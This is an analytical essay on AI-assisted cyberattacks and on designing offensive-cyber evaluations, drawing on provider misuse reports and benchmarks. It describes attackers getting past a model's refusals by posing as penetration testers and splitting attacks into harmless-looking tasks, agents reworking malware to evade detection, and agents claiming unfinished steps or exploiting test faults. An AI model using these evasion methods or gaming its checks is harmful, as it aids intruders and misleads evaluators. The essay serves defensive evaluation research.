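Phishing does serious harm whether or not AI has made it worse. Phishing and business email compromise together accounted for about $3.3 billion in reported losses in 2025, or 16% of the losses in the FBI's report. That figure includes some losses from mailboxes hacked without phishing, but it omits phishing losses that the FBI records under other crimes. Someone can doubt that AI has increased phishing and still think that banks and employers should spend much more on preventing it.

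The loss figures are stronger evidence against a very large AI effect than against a small one. Suppose AI had made business email compromise succeed 4.5 times as often, matching the click ratio that Microsoft promotes and CSIS repeats. If nothing else had changed, losses would have grown from $2.7 billion in 2022 to more than $12 billion, but they reached $3.05 billion. Changes in reporting, prices and police work could easily mask an increase of 10% or 20%.

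AI could also help criminals without increasing reported losses. CSIS argues that AI's main effect so far has been to make existing attacks faster and cheaper. If a gang dismisses two of its three writers and steals the same amount, its profit rises but its victims' losses don't. The gang might later spend the extra profit on more money mules or better infrastructure, but the effect wouldn't appear in crime reports until it used them.

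A test of how well a model writes phishing email would do little to show whether AI has increased phishing. Developers already know that capable models can write it, so another high score is unlikely to change a release decision. The test would be more useful to a company that builds email filters and needs realistic examples, or to a developer checking whether its safeguards stop a model from helping with phishing.

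Researchers could test whether AI adds to the harm by studying an event that cuts off phishers' access to it, as Freenom's closure cut off their access to free web addresses. If an AI developer banned a large phishing gang's accounts, an email company could compare the gang's output and success in the weeks before and after. Little change would suggest that the gang could write without AI or had switched to a free model. A lasting fall in successful attacks would be better evidence that AI was helping than any count of complaints that mention it.

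## What attackers have used AI for

Crime statistics rarely show whether a criminal used AI, but AI companies can read what users ask their models to do. The companies' reports are the best evidence of which abilities attackers want, so an evaluator who thinks tests should follow real attacks would start with those reports.

### Routine help and agents' work

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each user's activity to techniques in ATT&CK. About 69% of the users had the model help build attack tools, nearly always malware, and 84% used it to evade defences. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

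The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers mostly used models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. For instance, some asked for the staff hierarchy of a company's finance department, which helps a phisher choose targets.

These requests alone can't show what limits attacks, and neither can the 12,000 attempts that Google recorded. But building malware was also the most expensive stage in Google DeepMind's cost survey. Since the two kinds of evidence agree, they give developers a stronger reason to test malware writing than either would alone.

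Attackers also hand whole stages of an attack to AI agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a server running agents that turned newly released software patches into working attacks without human help. The table compares examples of routine help with work that attackers gave to agents.

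| Stage | Routine help | Work done by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Listing staff in important departments | Mapping several organisations' networks at once |
| Weaponization | Writing and disguising malware | Rebuilding malware until security products stop detecting it |
| Delivery | Drafting phishing email | Registering domains, setting up hosting and sending the email |
| Exploitation | Explaining published flaws | Turning a patch into an exploit and launching it |
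| Installation | Writing remote-access programs | Creating a hidden account for later use |
| Command and control | Writing software to manage relay devices | Watching for newly compromised machines |
| Actions on objectives | Writing programs to export data | Copying databases and sorting the contents by value |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued that phishers depend more on cheap web addresses than on good writing. If so, an agent that keeps finding domains and hosting, as in the delivery example, would help them more than a better email would. But that example comes from an espionage operation that Anthropic links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. A state group can easily pay for domains, so the case doesn't show that ordinary fraudsters have solved the problem of finding cheap ones.

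The most common uses may not be the most dangerous. Guru and colleagues gave each user a risk score out of 100. The 54 users who moved between machines averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. Part of the gap may come from how the score is calculated, since a large contribution to harm raises it. Still, an intruder who can't leave the first machine usually can't reach much of value. An evaluator who tested only popular requests would miss the ability to move between machines, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 questions did.

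### The espionage campaign of September 2025

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

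People chose the targets and told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data.

People still decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen passwords on sensitive systems, and which data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but that share of effort doesn't show how the attack would have gone without the people.

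Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. Its report names no victims and lists no technical traces, so outsiders can't easily check the 80% to 90% estimate. CSIS accepts that the case was significant but disputes how well it represents other attackers. The case was one of the first confirmed of its kind, and a state group probably had resources that most criminals lack.

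CSIS considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative. One capable operator used Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and ChatGPT to work faster, but personally directed every stage. Anthropic's later cases partly support CSIS, since people directed every step of several of the most serious ones. More autonomous attacks are therefore not always more harmful.

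Evaluations had given some warning of GTG-1002's attacks. Anthropic said its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that how quickly attackers used them at scale stood out. Hacking puzzles and cyber ranges already tested whether a model could break into a network and move through it. They were less suited to measuring what a group gains by attacking many organisations at once. A model that usually fails in a range can still be very useful to a spy with many targets. If an attack has a 10% chance of success against each of 30 independent targets, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96% (1 − 0.9^30).

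A capability test run with safeguards off also would not have shown that the group could get past Claude's refusals. Testing for that requires a separate exercise in which people try to disguise an attack as legitimate work.

### A lone hacktivist

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to target European political parties, news outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker broke into at least 14 of them. Claude helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. AI agents also studied targets and reviewed code.

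The attacker then built a search engine that combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including health identifiers. Visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says one person built the whole platform.

Evaluators were already testing the skills used to break in, for example with CVE-Bench's web application flaws. But much of the harm to the people whose records were in the database came from ordinary programming, which developers usually measure to show how useful a model is. A cyber evaluation that ends when the model gets into a system would miss that harm.

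### Attacks with ARTEX

In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free set of AI agents for testing networks. Attackers have used it since at least August. The user sets the target and goals, and the agents plan the attack, run it and report back. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect one.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft found six Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX. Microsoft said that ARTEX relies on existing attack techniques. ARTEX mainly makes attacks faster. In one campaign, attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and once took 15 minutes, according to ITmedia's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX*. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from South Korean financial institutions.

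Evaluations showed this ability before attackers were known to use it. AISI reported the first completed run of The Last Ones in April, four months before the first known misuse of ARTEX. The range also starts inside the network, which suits ARTEX because attackers often use it with stolen passwords. But some ARTEX attacks failed because security software blocked them or the stolen account had too few rights, so tests on a range without active defences would overstate how often such attacks succeed.

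### How much skill attackers still need

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Guru and colleagues found only a weak link between a user's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 (1 would be a perfect match). However, they designed the score to measure how concerning the AI use was, and say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

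CSIS expects attackers of middling ability to gain most, because they can spot a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work quickly. Beginners often can't tell when AI-written code is wrong. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a counterexample, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports a later FBI warning that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once.

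The record is stronger evidence that AI replaces labour than that it replaces skill. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report included two Chinese undergraduates, whose agents searched network equipment for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. They resemble the talented computer science undergraduate in Magic's threat model, but they were not novices. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

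We also can't tell from usage logs what these people could have done without AI. The hacktivist may have been either a beginner who depended on Claude or a good programmer who used it to save months of work. An uplift study could distinguish between these two cases.

### What the reports miss

Each AI company sees mainly its own users, as Anthropic acknowledges in the case of GTG-1002. If an attacker splits the work between providers, each sees only part of the attack. Google found a criminal group's zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to create, but it didn't think the group had used its own model, Gemini. It inferred the use of AI from features of the code, such as textbook-style comments and an invented severity score.

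Attackers can run open-weight models on their own computers, which leaves no provider logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that attackers will move to open-weight models once these are good enough for the price, or if safeguards on closed models become too strict. The reports would then show less misuse even if attackers used AI more.

Uneven detection also distorts the counts. Suppose a company catches 60% of users who break into networks, because their activity stands out, but only 10% of those who write phishing email, which can look like marketing. If it bans 60 accounts of each kind, the true numbers are 100 intruders and 600 phishers. Guru and colleagues also left out accounts whose activity they couldn't describe in enough detail. The share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge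 that better detection may explain some of the rise.

Companies then choose what to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical ones. Some companies also sell security products. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents its November findings together with an AI defence product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated autonomous attacks within three to six months. Google's commercial interest is a reason for caution about that forecast. But companies may also hold back cases that make their own models look dangerous, so it is hard to say whether the published cases overstate or understate attackers' use of AI.

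Some evidence doesn't depend on what providers log. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon set up decoy AI services, and attackers' agents sent these decoys records of their campaigns. Google found the patch-exploiting agents on a server that the operator had left exposed. Both methods work best against careless attackers, so they probably miss the most capable ones.

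### Whether tests should wait for incidents

Supporters of broad testing can argue that incidents come too late to guide evaluations. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes cases from as early as December 2025, and none of its hacking cases involved the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, so it provides little evidence of what criminals could do with them. CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. By November, Google had found agents writing and launching exploits without human involvement. A developer who relied on CSIS's assessment, which was reasonable at the time, would have had only a few months to prepare.

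Tests that ignore past incidents can miss how attackers work. North Korean operatives, for example, have used AI to invent identities, disguise themselves in video interviews and do the remote jobs they got. According to CSIS, OpenAI confirmed that the operatives used its models for coding assignments and interview preparation. A hacking test measures little of this threat, because the operatives get access by being hired.

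Incidents can also show a bottleneck starting to ease. Anthropic found a criminal using bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and pass their identity checks. Amazon's decoys recorded another campaign that used live deepfakes to pass such checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Neither company showed that thieves used the accounts to receive stolen money. If thieves did, AI could help ease the shortage of money mules, and no test of phishing email would reveal that.

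The delay is a good reason to test an ability before it appears in an attack. Past attacks can still make tests more realistic. Based on GTG-1002, evaluators could give a model several targets and check whether it invents results. They could also add active defences, based on the ARTEX failures.

Evaluators could also use past incidents to check whether their tests give useful warnings. They could rebuild the GTG-1002 campaign as a cyber range and run it on models released before September 2025. If those models failed, the range would be missing something the attackers had, perhaps their software for splitting up tasks or the people who checked Claude's work.

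## How ease of testing shapes what is tested

Even evaluators who know how attackers work need a test that a small team can run and score. They may be tempted to start with whatever is easy to measure and decide afterwards which threat it represents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda make the related criticism that theoretical interest, more than evidence of real risk, may have guided research on AI attacks.

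### Adversarial images and phishing email

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main evidence is the thousands of papers on adversarial images. Researchers showed that such methods might fool self-driving cars and malware detectors, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented harm from criminals using them. They see a similar pattern in research on AI-written phishing.

Attackers in both fields already had easy methods that worked, such as wearing a mask to fool a camera or reusing last month's phishing email. Researchers showed that a new method was effective, but paid less attention to why an attacker would switch to it.

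In other ways the two cases are quite different. Phishing was a common crime long before language models, whereas attackers were not using adversarial images. The dispute over phishing is only about how much AI adds to it, and the Black Basta chats show that some criminals have adopted the tools.

How much was missing depends on which attacks count. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for attacks that use gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to an image would affect the system's answer. An attacker can also fool a detector by trial and error. Anthropic has since described agents that rebuilt malware until security products stopped detecting it. This has the same purpose as an adversarial image, but it would not count under a definition that requires gradients.

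Adversarial images were also very easy to study. A researcher could alter pictures from a public collection on one computer, and a program could immediately check whether the label had changed. Hacking puzzles have the same advantages, but phishing trials on people don't, so adversarial images are a better warning about puzzles than about phishing trials. The comparison is imperfect even for puzzles, because a convenient test can still measure a skill that matters. Attackers did go on to use AI to break into networks, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

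### What the critics' own test left out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda based their 100 questions for chat assistants on techniques in ATT&CK. They wrote each question in two versions, one that revealed the malicious purpose and one in neutral, detailed wording. For example, the first version might ask for help debugging code that smuggles a file past a company's defences, while the second might show the same code and ask why it isn't saving the file.

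They gave the questions to three models, all now well out of date, and ran each test five times. For comparison, they also used requests from two existing tests, HarmBench and CyberSecEval 2. HarmBench's requests are blunt, such as one for instructions on hacking into someone's online accounts. A language model wrote the CyberSecEval 2 requests from short descriptions written by people.

| Model | Agreed to HarmBench requests | Agreed to CyberSecEval 2 requests | Agreed when the purpose was stated | Agreed to neutral wording | Answered neutral wording correctly |
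|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Blunt requests are the easiest to write, and the models refused most of them. A developer who tested only those would have greatly overestimated how well its safeguards worked against a careful attacker. However, answering a neutral question isn't always a failure, since someone who asks how to wipe a disk permanently may just want privacy.

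Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate because they judged that an assistant could speed up known techniques but wouldn't guide a complete novice through a whole attack or let an attacker hit many more victims at once.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test had no questions on three of the ATT&CK tactics they listed: initial access, lateral movement and resource development. It therefore left out phishing email, which belongs to initial access, and buying web addresses, which belongs to resource development. They suspected that the supply of web addresses limits phishing.

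The need for easy scoring shaped the critics' test as well. They say they chose techniques for which they could write a detailed question and check the answer automatically, either by searching it for certain words or by running the model's code in a sealed environment. They also point out that initial access is hard to ask about outside a real attack because it depends on the exact target.

The gaps affect the accuracy figures more than the verdict, which rests mainly on reasoning about attackers' costs and skills. But the verdict covers only the kind of help the test measured. A model that excelled at guiding an intruder from machine to machine could deserve a higher rating, and this test would not have shown it.

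### Which tests are easy to run

Scoring capture-the-flag puzzles is almost entirely automatic. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a 39-puzzle version of Cybench in which the model has three chances to submit each puzzle's hidden string. The evaluator runs the set three times and averages the results. Nobody has to read the model's work, and the evaluator can repeat the test on every new model.

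A phishing trial on people takes much more preparation than a hacking puzzle. Researchers need volunteers or an employer's cooperation, and usually approval from an ethics committee because they deceive the participants. They can't easily reuse the same people, since anyone who learns that the first email was fake will be more suspicious of the next. Convenience therefore explains why hacking puzzles are popular much better than it explains why researchers run phishing trials.

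Some phishing research is easy, though. Hazell avoided the difficult part by never sending the emails he generated. Convenience also helps explain why the trials on people stop at measuring clicks. A web server records clicks automatically, but measuring whether a click leads to a stolen payment would require a bank's help and much more deception.

Researchers may have had reasons other than ease of testing to study phishing. Most people have received a phishing email and can judge a sample, while few know what lateral movement is. Companies that sell email filters and staff training also have a reason to publicise the threat.

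Timing may matter even more, because language models could write fluent email well before they could do much hacking. In 2023, researchers studying AI misuse had few other abilities to test that were both impressive and plausibly harmful. If this explanation is right, researchers should have moved towards testing hacking as models improved. AISI did cut back its spear phishing trials, but it said this was because the existing evidence was good enough.

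Automatic scoring is common in tests of hacking. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 benchmarks for AI systems that break into computers. Eight use hacking puzzles, six use documented software flaws, and five simulate longer attacks. Eleven mainly report whether the model passed or failed, in some cases after several attempts, and only four give credit for completing part of a task. The survey covers only this kind of hacking, so the lack of phishing trials in it doesn't show that researchers neglected phishing.

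Puzzles dominated the benchmarks of 2023 and 2024, but researchers have since built more tests that use real vulnerabilities and longer attacks. They evidently accepted the harder work once the limits of puzzles became clear.

When a test reuses public puzzles, the model may have seen the answers in training. He et al. describe a study that ran the same agent on an old set of puzzles and in live competitions. It found 71 cases in which agents had recalled an answer instead of solving the puzzle. Agents can also take shortcuts that automatic scoring doesn't catch. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that an agent may exploit a fault in the test environment instead of completing the task.

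### The stages that benchmarks miss

Retrieving a hidden string proves that a model got into a system once, but not that it could get back in a week later, which a spy would usually want. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) finds that researchers have studied installation and persistence much less than finding and exploiting flaws. Google DeepMind's team made a similar complaint about persistence in 2025.

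Scoring difficulties don't fully explain this gap. An evaluator could restart the machine or change its settings, then have a program check whether the intruder still has access. Such a test takes longer to build than a puzzle, but it wouldn't need grading by hand.

Many benchmarks also do not test whether a model can find a flaw. In one study that He and colleagues review, GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 real flaws when given a description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions. A newer benchmark, CyberGym-E2E, requires a model to find a flaw, prove that it is real and fix it. Models completed all three steps 7.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% when they only had to write the fix. A test that supplies the flaw can therefore make a model look far more dangerous than it would be to an organisation whose flaws nobody has found.

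*CTFExplorer* (2026) points out that most puzzle tests also supply the target. A real intruder might have to choose among hundreds of machines, most of them useless.

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't show which part of an attack a model can't do. An agent that completes every step but fails to submit the string scores zero, just like one that never made a serious attempt. *ExploitBench* (2026), the benchmark on which Astra scored 100%, instead divides building an exploit into 16 achievements, from running the faulty code to taking full control. Like AISI's count of completed steps, this shows partial progress.

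Partial credit is harder to award reliably. Some benchmarks use a language model to judge how far an agent got, but the agent may claim steps it never completed. *ExploitBench* warns that language models are poor at distinguishing claimed steps from completed ones at the detailed stages of an exploit. Automatic checks are still valuable for awarding partial credit if the evaluator builds enough of them.

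The survey by He and colleagues is more useful for its account of what benchmarks cover than for its scores, many of which come from old models. For example, it lists a best score of 12.5% on CVE-Bench, although OpenAI had reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

Jackson and colleagues recommend matching tests to ATT&CK so that evaluators don't concentrate on one type of attack, such as web exploits. Doing this would have exposed the empty categories in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test. But ATT&CK mostly describes what attackers do to computer systems, so a developer could cover every tactic and still not test whether AI helps a gang launder money.

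*Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, from the security company Irregular, uses a different list. It separates capabilities, such as reconnaissance, from domains, the settings in which an attacker uses them. Reconnaissance before an attack might involve reading staff profiles, while inside a network it might involve studying traffic between machines. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a single reconnaissance score would be misleading.

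Irregular's list includes staying hidden and phishing, even with fake video or voices. It excludes using human agents and buying from criminal markets, such as recruiting money mules or buying stolen passwords would involve, because Irregular considers these part of other kinds of evaluation. If the team responsible for those evaluations doesn't consider money mules a cyber threat, nobody will test whether an AI can recruit them, even though neither team found the test too difficult.

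A gap in one set of tests can also carry over into later work. For example, Murray and colleagues had to use hacking benchmarks to estimate the risk from phishing.

### Matching the test to the attacker

An evaluator can pick the right threat and still test it with the wrong attacker in mind. To prevent this, Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table shows one of Zhang's examples, a group of five criminals who want quick money. The last column applies Zhang's general advice to a test for this group.

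| Attribute | The group's level | What the test should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Builds software around AI models (3 of 5) | Connecting the model to other tools |
| Prior knowledge of hacking | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions (2 of 5) | Testers with basic knowledge, not experts |
| Organisation | A few people with an informal leader (2 of 5) | Several people sharing the work |
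| Infrastructure | Controls its own equipment (3 of 4) | Similar servers and software |
| Money | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) | A large budget for running the model |
| Time | One day to one week (2 of 5) | Several sessions over a few days |

The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4), so the scheme can describe an attacker precisely but doesn't help a developer decide which attackers to test. It also leaves out the attacker's aims. Some levels also need work. The group in the example rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang assigns it the level for equipment that attackers control themselves. Zhang based the money levels mainly on what terrorists spent on past plots, which may be a poor guide to fraud.

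The scheme still helps spot mismatches. For example, SaferAI's amateur phisher has at most $1,000 to spend, but Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building their automated phishing system at $16,120. An amateur with an ordinary chatbot might do much worse, so trials of such systems better represent a small gang with a programmer.

A test can also give the model too little time or too few attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 100. An evaluator who stops at five could wrongly reassure a developer worried about a patient, well-funded attacker. Zhang cites AISI's finding that models succeed more often at cyber tasks when they can process more text, and argues that evaluators with small budgets have therefore underestimated what attackers could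 do.

Better software around the model can have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used such software to get more cyber ability out of some models than developers found in tests before release. Evaluators should therefore work hard to get the best performance from a model when they test for threats from states. The same effort could exaggerate the danger from amateurs, unless someone is likely to publish the software, as happened with ARTEX.

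Evaluators also need to compare the model with what attackers already have. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend this, but they didn't measure how many of their own 100 questions an attacker could have answered with a search engine. If an attacker could have answered 50 that way, GPT-4's score of 52% would be weak evidence that it added anything except speed. They would have learned more about risk from a control group using ordinary tools than from another hundred questions.

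### The cost of a more realistic test

Most tests that are easy to run have no defenders. One benchmark in the survey by He and colleagues added firewalls that filter traffic to a website, and every model tested scored zero on the tasks that required getting past them. Those models are now old, but the result shows how much a score can depend on a defence that puzzles leave out.

Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* to correct several of these faults. It studies a real incident, records the attacker's decisions, and turns them into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires. It then builds a new simulated organisation in which the model has to find a route. Monitoring software reacts to what the model does, and simulated employees with different levels of caution respond to its messages. In some scenarios, the model has to pick out a password from a recording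 of a meeting.

Irregular tests individual tasks, sequences of steps and whole campaigns, which can reveal problems that single tasks miss. For example, a model may be able to write a good deceptive message and use a stolen password, but forget which identity it gave an employee two days earlier. Testing at all three levels lets Irregular check whether a model fails because it lacks a skill or because it can't combine its skills.

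The evidence for its realism is limited. Irregular says the simulated employees behave as people did in security research, but gives no figures for how closely they match. Models asked to judge phishing email have differed widely from each other and from people, so the match needs checking. Irregular also focuses on the help AI gives attackers with little skill. A model that completes a campaign alone might guide a beginner through one, but only a trial with beginners could show whether they would follow its advice correctly.

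Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn them in training. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the scenarios are fair. Letting a few independent experts inspect them would be a reasonable compromise.

Building scenarios from incidents also takes information that is hard to collect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that knowledge of past operations is scattered across incident reports, academic studies and security companies' publications, which describe attacks inconsistently. It calls for a shared dataset that records each attacker's aims, limits and abilities, along with the target's defences. Evaluators could then choose a realistic threat and build a good test with less work, because they would not each have to reconstruct the same attacks.

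To expose tests chosen for convenience, Zhang suggests that developers describe in their safety policies the attackers they are worried about, then explain in each model's report how the tests matched those descriptions. An outside body would check both and keep a public register, with sensitive details removed. If every developer said it feared organised fraud but tested its models only on hacking puzzles, the register would make the mismatch obvious. A developer could still write its description to fit the tests it already had, so the outside body would also need to ask why the developer chose those attackers.
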